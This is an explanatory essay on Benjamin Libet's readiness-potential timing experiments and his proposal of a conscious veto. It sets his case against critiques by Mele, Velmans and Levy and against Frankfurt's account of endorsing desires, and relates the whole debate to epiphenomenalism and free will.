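# Conscious veto, control over action, and epiphenomenalism

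## The three questions behind conscious stopping

In a conscious veto, a person stops an action they have already begun to prepare and is aware of stopping it. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet brought the idea into debates about free will in the 1980s. His experiments suggested that the brain starts preparing a spontaneous movement before the person is aware of wanting to move, and he proposed that the person can still consciously stop the movement. Epiphenomenalists, in the original sense of the word, hold that brain processes produce conscious experiences but that these experiences have no effect on the brain or body, so consciousness could never stop an action.

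Someone types an angry reply to their boss, moves to click "Send", and at the last moment holds back. Filevich and Kühn open their 2012 review, *Intentional inhibition in human action*, with this example and point out that holding back does not remove the reason for acting. The person is still angry and still wants to say so. The example raises three separate questions.

1. Can a person stop an action that is already under preparation?
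2. Does the stopping depend on the person's awareness of the urge to act, or of the decision to hold back?
3. If it does, does the experience do the stopping, or does the brain process that goes with the experience?

Even if the finger was on its way to the button and stopped, that doesn't show that the writer stopped it consciously. An unconscious process in the writer's brain might have cancelled the movement, and the writer might have learned of it a moment later, as the thought "better not". The writer would then remember deciding to stop, even though the conscious decision came after the movement had been cancelled. The writer might also have been aware of the urge all along while the decision to resist it formed unconsciously, which is why the question about awareness covers both the urge and the decision.

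Suppose researchers found that people never stop an urge they have not noticed. Awareness would then matter in some sense, but noticing an urge also involves a neural process. That process might cancel the movement and separately produce the feeling of noticing, with the feeling contributing nothing. This would be a common-cause structure, in which one event causes two others and neither of those causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives the example of touching a hot stove. People pull their hand away before they feel pain, so the pain cannot have caused the withdrawal; the burn caused both. This shows only that withdrawal does not need pain, but an epiphenomenalist can hold that milder cases work the same way without our noticing.

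### What the terms mean

If the writer had decided at breakfast never to answer the boss, no movement towards the button would have begun, so there would have been nothing to veto. Filevich and Kühn distinguish such early decisions from late ones, which block an action after its preparation has started. They reserve the term "intentional inhibition" for late stopping that the person chooses without an external signal. Freezing because the boss walked in would not count, since the signal would be external. Intentional inhibition is difficult to study because it leaves no behaviour to measure, and a stopped action looks the same from the outside as one the person never prepared.

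"Awareness" covers at least two things. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Concepts of Consciousness*, separates phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, which a mental content has when it is available for reasoning, report and the rational control of action. For the writer angry at the keyboard, the feeling of anger is phenomenal consciousness, while the ability to think about the anger, mention it and take it into account is access consciousness. Access consciousness is tied to control of action by definition, so it would not be surprising if it helped people to stop. The question about the experience itself concerns the felt quality, and it is much harder to establish whether that also has an effect.

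*What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes intentions as attitudes towards plans, with the basic function of getting those plans carried out. Wanting to attend two parties on the same evening doesn't settle which one to attend, but forming an intention to go to one of them does. Similarly, the angry writer may have an urge to click without intending to. A conscious intention is one that the person is aware of having. People often signal for a turn without thinking about it, which is hard to describe if intentions are conscious by definition, as some researchers hold.

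In this debate, control means that what happens depends on what the person decides. If the writer had decided to send the message, for example, it would have gone. Libet's *Do We Have Free Will?* gives examples of movements that people don't control. When a surgeon stimulates a patient's motor cortex, the muscles contract, but the patient reports that the stimulator imposed the movement. In alien hand syndrome, which can follow damage to the frontal part of the brain, a hand may undo the shirt that its owner is trying to button. These people know that their hands are moving, so a person can be aware of a movement without controlling it. Conscious control requires the outcome to depend on a conscious state.

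In philosophy, one set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains this with a forged El Greco. A copy that matches the original molecule for molecule must have the same arrangement of colours but can have a different price, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the molecules and the price does not. If experience supervenes on the physical, two physically identical people have identical experiences. Nearly everyone accepts some version of this, including dualists, who think that mind and matter are distinct. The disagreement is over whether the connection is only a law of nature or something stricter. Either way, no experimenter can remove an experience without changing the physical state, which makes it difficult to test whether the experience has any effect of its own.

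Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Montero explains in *Varieties of Causal Closure* why the principle isn't simply "every physical event has a physical cause". That version is too strong because the big bang may have had no cause, and too weak because the physical cause might be only part of the cause, with a non-physical mind supplying the rest. Montero's principle still permits a non-physical cause alongside the sufficient physical one. A stronger principle, which she treats separately, rules that out. In the email example, closure implies that if anything was sufficient to halt the finger, something physical was sufficient.

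### Classical and local epiphenomenalism

Classical epiphenomenalism holds that physical events cause all conscious mental events, and that conscious mental events have no physical effects. Kozuch (2020), in *Consciousness and Action*, illustrates it with a person who steps on a thorn and shrieks. Stepping on the thorn causes pain, but the pain does not cause the shriek. If this holds for every pain, wish and decision, then no feeling of deciding has ever stopped anyone from moving a finger. People usually hold this view because they accept causal closure and believe that experiences are not physical.

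Local epiphenomenalism is narrower, and its supporters argue for it from experiments. They claim that conscious intentions do not cause certain actions we credit to them, but they can allow that consciousness has effects elsewhere. For example, someone might flex a wrist on a whim and feel that the wish to flex caused the movement. A local epiphenomenalist about such movements says that an unconscious process caused the movement and that the conscious wish was a by-product. Pain in the same wrist might still cause the person to see a doctor. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, describes one version, "modular epiphenomenalism", on which one brain system produces the action and another produces the experience of willing it.

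The views also differ over the brain process underlying a conscious intention. A classical epiphenomenalist can accept that this process causes the movement and deny only that the conscious intention causes anything. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018) uses "scientific epiphenomenalism" for the thesis that conscious intentions play no part in causing bodily movements, and that the physical correlates of those intentions play none either. An experiment could refute this thesis by showing that the physical correlate does contribute, but that result would not count against the classical view. Establishing scientific epiphenomenalism would not establish the classical view either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism notes that the empirical findings do not even purport to show that conscious episodes contribute nothing to people's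 reports of them.

### Libet's timing experiment

The best-known evidence for a local claim comes from *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983), which compared when the brain begins to prepare a voluntary movement with when the person first becomes aware of wanting to make it.

To measure brain activity, Libet's team used the readiness potential (RP), a slow negative shift in the averaged EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) that precedes self-initiated movement. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described it in 1965. Background activity tends to hide the shift in a single recording, so the team computed each RP by aligning 40 recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them.

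Six right-handed college students took part, and the published timings come from five of them. Each student half-reclined in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small oscilloscope screen about two metres away. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but it went round in 2.56 seconds, so each "second" marked on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). The student let the spot go round once and then, whenever they felt like it, abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand. To discourage planning, the experimenters asked the students "to let the urge to act appear on its own". Electrodes on the forearm detected when the muscle first became active, and that moment served as time zero.

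A few seconds after each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. This reported moment is the W-time. The experimenters described the experience to be timed as wanting, an urge, an intention or a decision, and the students mostly chose "wanting" or "urge". By the definitions of Triggiani and colleagues, these are less than an intention, so the usual description of the W-time as the time of conscious intention goes slightly beyond what the students reported.

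People may well misjudge the position of a fast-moving spot, so the team tried to measure the error. In separate series, the student stayed still while the experimenter delivered a weak electrical pulse to the back of the hand at an unpredictable time. The student then reported where the spot had been when they felt the pulse. On average, students placed the pulse about 50 ms before its actual time.

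| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| RP onset, series with some planning | 1,025 ms |
| RP onset, main group of spontaneous series | 535 ms (usually given as 550) |
| Reported awareness of wanting to move (W-time) | 204 ms |
| W-time after the skin-stimulus correction | about 150 ms |
| Reported awareness of actually moving | 86 ms |

The correction subtracts the error in dating a touch from the reported time of the urge. With times before the movement written as negative numbers, −200 − (−50) = −150. If students date an urge too early by the same 50 ms as a touch, they became aware of the urge only 150 ms before the muscle acted. The gap between RP onset and awareness then grows from about 350 ms to about 400 ms. Libet and colleagues offered this as an approximation, and it can only be one, because nobody has an outside record of when an urge begins. One of the five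 students dated the touch too late, so the correction made that student's time of awareness earlier.

The averaged RP still began before the average W-time in all 37 series. In 36 series the team also compared individual W-times with the onset of the averaged RP, and in 26 of these, none of the 40 reports in each series fell before it. The size of the gap varied, however. In five spontaneous series the main shift began only about 270 ms before movement, less than 100 ms before the uncorrected W-time. Because an RP exists only as an average, the team could not compare RP onset with W-time for any individual movement. According to Triggiani and colleagues, later laboratories have generally confirmed that the RP begins first. Researchers still dispute what the RP marks and how accurately W-time dates an awareness.

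### Why the result looked like a threat

In the traditional picture of free will, as Libet describes it, the conscious wish should appear before or with the RP and "command the brain" to act. Libet found it intuitively unlikely that a wish would appear half a second or more before the movement. Haggard and Libet later turned the traditional picture into an explicit test. If the conscious intention preceded the RP, it could have started the preparation for movement, but if it followed the RP, it had to be a consequence of that brain activity rather than its cause. In the 1983 data, the intention followed the RP. The inference that it did not start the preparation rests on three assumptions: that the RP marks the point at which the brain initiates the movement, that W-time is roughly right, and that causes do not come after their effects.

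Many readers thought the result had implications beyond wrist movements. Kozuch notes that, if it generalises to most intentional action, it would be a problem for compatibilists as well as for people who believe in a will that escapes the laws of nature. Compatibilists think that people can be free even in a deterministic world. They disagree about what freedom requires, but plausibly most of them think the conscious will must in some way cause a free action. According to the philosopher Nadine Elzein, neuroscientists typically regard any threat to the conscious mind's power to cause action as a threat to free will. The result also raised a worry about self-knowledge. If we feel that our urges move our hands and they do not, we are subject to a causal illusion, and it becomes harder to dismiss epiphenomenalism as obviously absurd.

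A conscious intention that did not start the process leading to a movement may still help cause the movement. The activity behind the RP might lead to the intention, and the intention, or its neural correlate, might then be needed for the hand to move. Ruling this out requires assuming that the movement needs nothing further once the RP has begun, which Libet and colleagues did not assume. They confined their conclusion to quick, spontaneous acts and allowed that conscious deliberation might still initiate others. They also observed that even in their own experiment awareness came 150 to 200 ms before the muscle acted, which seemed to leave room for a conscious veto. Some of the students in the experiment said that they had felt an urge to move, suppressed it, and waited for another.

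## Libet's case for a conscious veto

Libet did not think his results ruled out free will. In *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action* (1985), he proposed that conscious will can permit or prevent a voluntary act but does not initiate it. He later described unconscious initiatives as "bubbling up" in the brain, with the conscious will selecting which go forward and which stop. On this view, the writer of the angry email cannot help having the impulse to click "Send" but can consciously stop the click.

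### The 100 ms window

After the skin-stimulus correction, Libet's students became aware of the urge about 150 ms before the muscle acted. They could not have used all of that time to stop. In the last 50 ms, according to Libet, the primary motor cortex is already activating the motor nerve cells in the spinal cord, and the rest of the cortex can no longer prevent the movement. He therefore put the point of no return, the latest moment at which a person can still stop a prepared movement, at 50 ms before muscle activity. The time left for a conscious veto is:

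150 ms − 50 ms = 100 ms

The summary of the 1985 paper gives "150 ms or so" as the time for conscious control, so the better-known figure of 100 ms is more cautious. Its accuracy still depends on the two numbers used to calculate it. Without the skin-stimulus correction, awareness comes 200 ms before the muscle acts, which leaves 150 ms for conscious control. But if people become aware of an urge 100 ms later than the corrected time, no time is left. In the time available, the person must both decide against the urge and have that decision take effect in the motor cortex. Libet argued only that 100 ms would be enough for a conscious process to affect the outcome.

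### The evidence that people veto

Libet thought the existence of a veto "not in doubt", because everyone has had an urge to do something socially unacceptable, such as shouting an obscenity at a professor, and has held back. No brain recordings exist for when his students suppressed an urge to flex, because the computer stored the preceding EEG only when the muscle became active. Nobody knows whether an RP came before the suppressed urges, although Batthyany writes in *Mental Causation After Libet and Soon* that one did.

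In a separate experiment published in 1983, Libet, Wright and Gleason avoided the recording problem by fixing the time of the movement in advance, which let them line up the recordings without a muscle signal. They told subjects to prepare to flex their fingers at a set clock time, and then to veto the developing intention about 100 to 200 ms before that time. The subjects held still, yet a large RP came before the veto. Until about 150 to 250 ms before the set time, it resembled the RPs that precede planned movements. Libet concluded that the subjects had been preparing to act and had then aborted the action.

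If Libet was right, a readiness potential (RP) does not commit a person to moving. Any veto theory depends on this, because a veto would be impossible if preparation always led to movement.

Mele, in *Free Will and Science*, doubts that these subjects vetoed an intention. The experimenters had told them not to flex, and they meant to comply, so they intended from the start not to flex at the prearranged time. To have vetoed an intention to flex, they would also have needed to intend to flex at that time. Mele asks how a normal person could be settled both on doing something at a certain moment and on not doing it then.

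Batthyany reproduces the recordings with a caption saying that there was an intention to move. Mele's reading seems better, at least if an intention is an attitude that settles what one will do. The subjects may well have felt an urge as the time approached, or got their fingers ready, but neither requires an intention to flex. Stopping a movement one has begun to prepare would still be a veto in the sense used here. However, Mele also raises the possibility that the subjects were imagining the movement, and he cites Spence and Frith's remark that imagining a movement and preparing one produce very similar brain activity. If the subjects were imagining it, there may have been little real preparation to stop.

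Mele then uses the experiment to challenge Libet's account of ordinary movements. The subjects produced something like an RP without intending to flex, so perhaps the similar activity before real movements does not reflect an intention either. It might reflect an urge, or something that tends to cause one, with the intention forming later. Mele supports this with a reaction-time study by Haggard and Magno, in which people watching a Libet clock pressed a button as soon as they heard a signal. Their muscles became active an average of 231 ms after the signal. If hearing the signal gave them an intention to press, that intention took less than 231 ms to produce muscle activity. An intention formed at RP onset in Libet's experiment would have taken about 550 ms. It is more plausible that Libet's subjects formed their intentions near the W-time, about 200 ms before the muscle acted.

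Libet proposed a conscious veto because he thought the brain had already decided to move. If the early RP marks only an urge or its causes, the person may still have the whole decision to make when the urge becomes conscious. This would leave more room for conscious control but weaken Libet's reason for describing that control as a veto.

The prearranged-time experiment has two further weaknesses as evidence for a conscious veto. First, the experimenters had decided that the subjects would stop, and roughly when, so the subjects weren't choosing whether to act. Second, the figure of 100 to 200 ms comes from the instructions, and without a movement there is no muscle signal to show how closely the subjects followed them. The students who suppressed spontaneous urges did choose to stop themselves, so their reports are closer to what Libet wanted to explain. But a report that an urge came and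 no movement followed doesn't show whether the conscious decision stopped the movement or the urge was already fading.

### Why Libet rejected a conscious trigger

Consciousness might also have controlled the movement by triggering it. Preparation would then lead to movement only if a further conscious event occurred, whereas with a veto it leads to movement unless the person stops it. In 1985 Libet left both possibilities open and wrote that a conscious trigger might be necessary. By the time of *Do We Have Free Will?* he thought a trigger unlikely.

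Libet gave two reasons for doubting that voluntary acts need a conscious trigger. First, he saw no evidence for such a trigger comparable to the evidence he believed he had for the veto. Second, people perform some voluntary acts so automatically that they can report no conscious wish to act. A small, brief readiness potential precedes these acts, and they go to completion without a conscious trigger.

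The second reason is weaker than it looks. Automatic acts show that some movements need no conscious trigger, but a movement that someone waits to make, while watching for an urge, might work differently. Libet observed that automatic acts have a smaller and shorter RP, which suggests that the two kinds of movement are prepared differently. The same reasoning could also apply to the veto. If people sometimes stop a movement without being aware of stopping, then stopping does not always need a conscious veto, and Libet would have to explain why consciousness is needed in the cases where people are aware of it.

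Libet also has to distinguish permitting a movement from triggering it. If the movement waits until the person consciously permits it, then the permission triggers it. Permission therefore has to mean only that the person does not veto the movement. The conscious will then contributes nothing active to most of what people do, and its contribution to an ordinary movement is that the person could have consciously vetoed it and did not.

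Libet was comfortable with this result. He pointed out that most of the Ten Commandments are prohibitions, and that religious and ethical teaching commonly calls for self-control. He also thought it wrong to treat an urge as sinful when the person has not acted on it. Former US president Jimmy Carter, for example, admitted to lustful urges and apparently felt sinful for having them. On Libet's account, people cannot consciously prevent such urges because they develop unconsciously, so a religion that condemns people for them sets a physiologically impossible standard. On this view, people can still be guilty of what they do, because they could have vetoed it.

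All of this assumes that wrist movements are a fair guide to voluntary action in general. Libet knew he was extrapolating, and compared his method to Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was made in one isolated system but holds for electrons everywhere. He also had some support from other researchers, who had found RPs before people began to speak or write, although they did not time the conscious wish. In his own experiments, the W-time stayed at about 200 ms before movement even when students had planned roughly when to act. He inferred that someone may deliberate all day, but the final process of acting now still begins unconsciously.

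Mele calls the generalisation "extremely bold". Libet's students had to pick one of many equally good moments, which Mele compares to choosing between corn flakes and wheat flakes when one likes both equally. Making an important decision in advance, for reasons, may be a very different process. The same problem applies to the veto, since a student who suppresses an urge to flex has no particular reason to do so and can wait for the next urge. The email writer has a reason to stop and may have been thinking about it for several minutes.

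### Does the veto begin unconsciously?

Libet saw that his own findings could count against a conscious veto, because if the urge to move begins unconsciously, the decision to veto it may too.

His earlier work made this worry particularly serious. He had concluded that the brain produces awareness of something only after about half a second (500 ms) of appropriate neural activity. A conscious veto within his window has to occur between 150 and 50 ms before the muscle would have acted. Adding 500 ms gives the time at which the neural activity behind it would have to start:

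| Awareness of the veto | Start of the neural activity behind it |
|---|---|
| 150 ms before movement | 150 + 500 = 650 ms before movement |
| 50 ms before movement | 50 + 500 = 550 ms before movement |

The RP starts about 550 ms before the movement, so the activity leading to the veto would have to start at the same time as the RP or up to 100 ms before it. That is 400 to 500 ms before the person became aware of the urge. Libet suspected that preparation for the movement starts earlier than the recorded RP, in some unknown area of the brain. If so, the activity leading to the veto could start after preparation for the movement had begun, but it would still start well before the person was aware of the urge.

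Libet replied that the veto is a control function, different from becoming aware of a wish. His half-second finding concerned awareness, so it might not apply to control. He added that no theory of mind and brain logically requires specific neural activity to precede and determine a conscious control function. He said this was true even of identity theory, which holds that mental events are brain events.

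Libet is right that even if the veto is a brain event, as identity theory holds, it takes a further assumption, such as determinism, to conclude that earlier brain events fixed it. But this only leaves open the possibility of an undetermined veto. Brain events ordinarily have earlier brain events among their causes, and Libet gives no independent reason to think that vetoes are an exception. He also noted that no experiment had ruled out a control process without unconscious origins, but he had no recordings of spontaneous vetoes, so his data could not have revealed such origins. Later researchers have looked for brain activity that precedes a decision to stop.

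Separating control from awareness raises a difficulty. The veto is supposed to be conscious, so the person must be aware of deciding to veto, and that awareness should need half a second like any other. Libet answered by distinguishing awareness from its contents (whatever the person is aware of), drawing on two of his own findings.

In one experiment, Libet's team electrically stimulated either the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, or the medial lemniscus, a pathway that carries touch signals to it. Both sites needed pulse trains of similar length before people felt anything, but people judged the resulting sensations to have occurred at different times. The content of awareness, in this case the timing of the sensation, differed even though the requirement for awareness was similar. In another experiment, people could correctly detect a signal without being aware of it, and the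 stimulation had to last about 400 ms longer for them to become aware of it. The content could therefore be the same with or without awareness.

Libet suggested that awareness of the decision to veto may need earlier unconscious activity, while the content of that awareness, the decision itself, does not. He also suggested that the awareness that develops after RP onset might cover the whole process at once, including the urge and the considerations for and against acting on it. On a charitable reading, the slow process that produces awareness is already complete when the urge becomes conscious, so a decision to veto can enter that awareness without another half-second delay.

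This would remove the timing problem in the table, but the veto could still have unconscious causes, because something has to change the content from "about to move" to "not moving". The detection experiment also fits the view of Libet's opponents rather well. In it, the brain registered the signal before there had been enough stimulation for the person to become aware of it. If a veto works the same way, the decision to stop forms in the brain before the person is aware of it, which is the possibility he wanted to exclude.

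### The argument from responsibility

Libet also resisted the idea of an unconscious veto because of its implications for responsibility. The psychologist Max Velmans had suggested that a veto that begins unconsciously could still be the person's own genuine choice and an exercise of free will. Libet found this unacceptable. He argued that free will implies we could hold someone consciously responsible for choosing to act or not to act. We do not hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously and without the possibility of conscious control, for example during a psychomotor epileptic seizure or because of Tourette's syndrome. Libet saw no reason to treat a healthy person's choice differently if it also develops unconsciously and the person has no conscious control over that process.

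The argument is about what free will requires and can't show that people meet the requirement. Someone who accepts every step might conclude that nobody has free will. Libet's comparison with seizures is also open to question. Giving a person a good reason to stop won't end a seizure. The email writer might stop after remembering that the boss decides on promotions, even if the writer's brain begins to weigh that fact unconsciously. This difference seems a reasonable basis for holding the writer responsible and excusing the patient, and it doesn't depend on whether the writer's decision had unconscious causes.

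Libet conceded that the factors on which a person bases a veto may develop unconsciously, but he denied that they directly specify the decision. This concession makes his position harder to hold. On this view, the writer's fear of the boss and the thought of tomorrow's meeting may both arise unconsciously, provided that the writer can still consciously accept or reject the act once they are in place. But then the writer doesn't consciously control where these reasons come from, and Libet argued that people must consciously control the process behind a choice to be responsible for it. He would have to explain why control over the last step is enough.

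### The conscious mental field

If earlier brain activity does not settle whether a person vetoes a movement, how does the conscious decision act on the neurons that control it? In 1994 Libet proposed a possible answer, the "conscious mental field". He suggested that the activity of the brain's nerve cells produces this field, that the field is the person's unified conscious experience, and that it can influence nerve cells without using the nerve connections between them. The proposal is a form of interactionism, the view that mind and brain affect each other.

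Libet proposed an experiment to test the theory, which is unusual for a theory of this kind. A surgeon would cut all the nerve connections between a small slab of a patient's cortex and the rest of the brain, leaving the slab in place with its blood supply intact. To make this ethically acceptable, Libet proposed using patients whose treatment already required removing that tissue. The experimenters would keep the slab in a working state, stimulate it electrically, and ask the patient to report any experience. Nerve signals could not travel from the slab to the areas that produce speech. If the patient still reported a sensation whenever the slab was stimulated, Libet would conclude that the field had carried the influence across the gap.

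Libet called the experiment difficult but feasible, and regretted that nobody had carried it out. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because surgery might leave the slab too damaged to contribute to experience. A positive result would be astonishing, but experimenters would first have to rule out uncut fibres and stray current in neighbouring tissue. Even then, an epiphenomenalist could say that the experimenters had discovered an unknown physical field and that the patient's experience was a by-product of it.

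The field would not solve Libet's problem with the veto either. Since brain activity produces the field, its state when someone vetoes an urge would presumably depend on what the brain was doing just before, so the veto could still have unconscious causes. To avoid this, Libet would need the field to do something that the preceding brain activity does not determine, and the slab experiment does not test for that.

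### Caused or uncaused

Libet's position has a problem if unconscious activity begins the veto as well as the movement, because the conscious will then initiates neither. As Mele points out, if an unconscious origin makes the decision to flex unfree, it would seem to make the decision to veto unfree as well.

Batthyany's distinction between passive urges and active decisions might help Libet. People can't choose to be hungry, for example, whereas decisions seem to depend on the person making them. It is therefore unsurprising that an urge to flex has unconscious origins, and the distinction is a fair reason not to infer that a decision to resist the urge has them too. But it doesn't explain how active decisions come about, and Batthyany argues only that Libet's results are compatible with conscious causation, not that it occurs.

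Mele finds two claims in Libet's writing about how a free veto relates to the unconscious processes that precede it. The weaker is that these processes are among the veto's causes but do not determine it. The stronger is that the veto does not depend causally on them at all.

If the weaker claim is true, two people could have exactly the same urge, reasons and brain activity up to the moment of decision, and one might veto while the other moved. Nothing about them beforehand would explain the difference, which makes it look like luck. The stronger claim adds a problem by cutting the veto off from the unconscious processes that give people many of their reasons for stopping. If the email writer's veto did not depend on the fear of losing the job, or on any other concern with unconscious origins, it would be hard to see it as self-control.

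Libet would reject the word "luck" and say that the conscious will makes the difference. He took seriously the view that conscious will sometimes has effects that do not follow known physical laws, and he considered how such effects might escape notice. They might fall within the uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows, or the will might act on only a few nerve cells, whose activity the brain then amplified. He admitted that this was speculative, but thought determinism was also unproven as an account of the will. Since almost everyone experiences themselves as choosing freely, he wanted fairly direct evidence before calling that experience an illusion.

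However, the experience of choosing is weak evidence on this point. When the writer holds back from clicking, it may well feel as though the decision came from the writer and could have gone the other way. But the writer can't tell from this feeling whether the decision had unconscious causes, because people don't experience such causes even when they exist. A non-physical influence on neurons would also need a separate defence against causal closure, which the 100 ms window doesn't provide.

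Libet could avoid these difficulties by accepting, as Velmans did, that the veto has unconscious causes. But he would then have to give up the claim that a choice with such causes cannot be free.

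## Control without an uncaused veto

Libet wanted the veto to have no unconscious causes because he thought that a choice with such causes could not be free. Compatibilists reject that assumption. When the email writer holds back from clicking "Send", compatibilists ask what kind of causes produced the veto. Fear of losing the job is an ordinary cause of self-control, while a muscle spasm is not.

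### Velmans's preconscious free will

Velmans, in *Preconscious Free Will*, accepts Libet's timing results and thinks that the decision to veto probably begins before awareness too. He still counts the decision as free, because he thinks a person includes their unconscious mind, their preconscious mind (the processing that comes before an experience and gives rise to it) and their conscious experience. The process that weighed the boss's temper against the pleasure of replying was part of the writer, so the choice was the writer's own, even if the writer became aware of it only after making it.

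Velmans separates three things that people may mean when they call a mental process conscious: that someone is conscious of the process, that it results in a conscious experience, or that consciousness affects how it runs. Reading, for example, results in an experience of the words and of understanding them, but readers are not conscious of the processing that makes this possible. Velmans thinks that people are partly aware of how they reach voluntary decisions, and that these decisions result in experiences, but that the experiences do not make the decisions.

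On Velmans's account, a preconscious decision is voluntary if the process behind it selects among options based on the person's needs, goals and estimates of the consequences. He assumes this process follows deterministic laws. The twitches of Parkinson's disease involve no such selection, and they feel different from chosen movements. Velmans thinks the feeling of choosing is generally accurate, though it can mislead, as when someone feels free to move a phantom limb.

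Libet replied that if deterministic processes fix the choice, the feeling of freedom is an illusion. Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, likewise argues that unconscious causes would threaten free will by making our experience of agency inaccurate. Velmans partly agrees, accepting that it is an illusion that the conscious feeling itself makes the choice. The remaining dispute is about what people experience when they decide. Velmans has to call the experience false if they experience the choice as starting in consciousness at that moment, but it can be true if they experience only that they are choosing between options for their own reasons. The second description seems closer to ordinary decisions, where people seldom notice how the deciding began.

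Velmans also argues that Libet's veto would have to be implausibly fast. A simple wish to flex a wrist takes about 350 ms of preconscious processing. Deciding to resist the wish for social reasons looks at least as complicated, because the person has to recall or imagine the consequences. Yet Libet allows this decision no more than 150 ms and no preconscious preparation. Libet could answer that the person may have thought about the consequences earlier. The email writer, for example, may have worried about the boss for several minutes. But that worrying would then be among the causes of the veto, which is close to what Velmans believes.

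Velmans's evidence from brain recordings is weaker. In a 1988 experiment by Chisholm and Karrer, adults and children lifted one finger while trying to keep the others still. When they succeeded, the slow brain potential before the movement was more positive than when other fingers moved too, which the researchers attributed to the effort of inhibiting unwanted movements. Finnish researchers found a similar positive shift when people steadied a rifle before firing. Libet objected that nobody in these studies was vetoing a voluntary act. Velmans agreed, but added that, as far as he knew, Libet had never tested a conscious veto either. That overlooks the experiment in which Libet's subjects prepared to flex at a set time and then held still, although they did so on instruction. The finger and rifle studies suggest that the brain can prepare to keep muscles still, but they don't show that it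 prepares to resist an urge.

### Levy's argument that Libet asks for the impossible

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Neuroethics*, challenges the demand for conscious control over the start of a decision. Suppose the writer's decision to hold back is free only if the writer consciously controls its start. People exercise control by deciding, so the writer would first have to decide to make that decision. The writer would also have to consciously control the start of that earlier decision, and of the one before it. This series either never ends or ends in a decision whose start the writer did not consciously control.

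Levy's argument doesn't depend on any measurement. Even if Libet had found that awareness came before the readiness potential (RP), his students would still not have consciously chosen when the wish to flex would arise. Levy concludes that the experiments pose no separate threat to free will, because nobody could have met the demand for such control, whatever the results.

Libet might reply that making a conscious decision is already an exercise of control, so it needs no earlier act of control. This is reasonable, but it undermines his case against Velmans. Libet refused to hold people responsible for choices that develop through a process they don't consciously control. If a decision can be an exercise of control even though nobody controlled its onset, an unconscious onset is not enough to show that the person lacked control.

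Levy's argument doesn't show that anyone is free, since a sceptic could accept it and conclude that free will is impossible. It also doesn't rule out a more modest requirement. According to the philosopher Stephen Morris, philosophers tend to believe that free will requires conscious decision-making to play some role in generating actions. A decision that begins unconsciously could meet this requirement by passing through a conscious stage without which the person would have acted differently. Experiments would have to establish whether decisions do pass through such a stage.

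### What endorsement adds

A person can also exercise control by letting an urge go forward. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives the best-known account of accepting a desire as one's own. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. Frankfurt is mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand the patients better, but not want to take it. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favour of the craving.

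Frankfurt contrasts two addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt writes that this addict can meaningfully describe the desire as "a force other than his own" (quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College). The other, whom he calls a wanton, may have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one moves him. For Frankfurt, people exercise freedom of the will when they bring the desire that moves them into line with their second-order volitions, which are their preferences about which desire moves them. The email writer does this by holding back because they don't want to act out of anger. So does someone who sends a complaint because they accept their anger as a good reason to complain.

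None of this requires the person to be aware of accepting the desire. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, notes that, for Frankfurt, someone may want to do something while unaware of wanting it. If someone can want a drug without being aware of it, they could presumably also want to be moved by a desire without being aware of that. A nurse who hurries to a patient without reflecting may be acting on a concern they would wholeheartedly accept, and it would be strange to call that concern less their own than a kindness they had thought over.

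Conscious endorsement seems to add a wider range of considerations. Once the writer notices the urge to reply, they can weigh it against a promise to stay calm, ask a colleague's advice or decide to wait until morning. If they accept the urge unconsciously, they may never take these considerations into account. But this is an advantage of access consciousness, and it is not evidence that the feel of the urge also contributes something.

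Frankfurt's account also faces a regress, because one can ask whether the person endorses the second-order volition. Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, reply with the example of a parent choosing between spending time with their children and attending a workshop that would help their career. While weighing the two desires, the parent discovers which one they want to strengthen, given the kind of person they hope to become. The example describes how a second-order desire can emerge from deliberation without a third-order desire to choose it, but it doesn't show that the parent had any control over the values that determined the outcome.

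Wittmann and colleagues answer that such control builds up over years of practice and comes in degrees. Their scale runs from a heroin addict in urgent need of the next dose to an experienced meditator who can consider many options. They assume without argument that determinism is compatible with free will. But their proposal explains how people can influence which urges they will have later, even though they can't choose the urge they have now.

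### Is failing to veto a kind of consent?

Even if people can veto their urges, not vetoing an urge doesn't always amount to consenting to it. Silence counts as consent only in some situations. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the members who heard the question and had time to answer have arguably agreed, but a member who was asleep has not.

Suppose a dinner guest feels an urge to tease the host about the burnt potatoes. The guest notices the urge, judges that the host will laugh, and makes the joke. The guest knew what they were about to do, had time to stop, and had a reason to go ahead, so we can fairly say they consented. Endorsing an urge in this way involves more than not vetoing it.

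Suppose that during the host's speech the same guest starts drumming their fingers on the table, without noticing either the urge or the drumming. Like the member asleep at the meeting, the guest had the general ability to keep still but no occasion to use it. Failing to resist the urge does not by itself mean that they unconsciously endorsed it. That claim would need some sign that they accept the urge, for example that they drum whenever they want a speech to end and would defend doing so.

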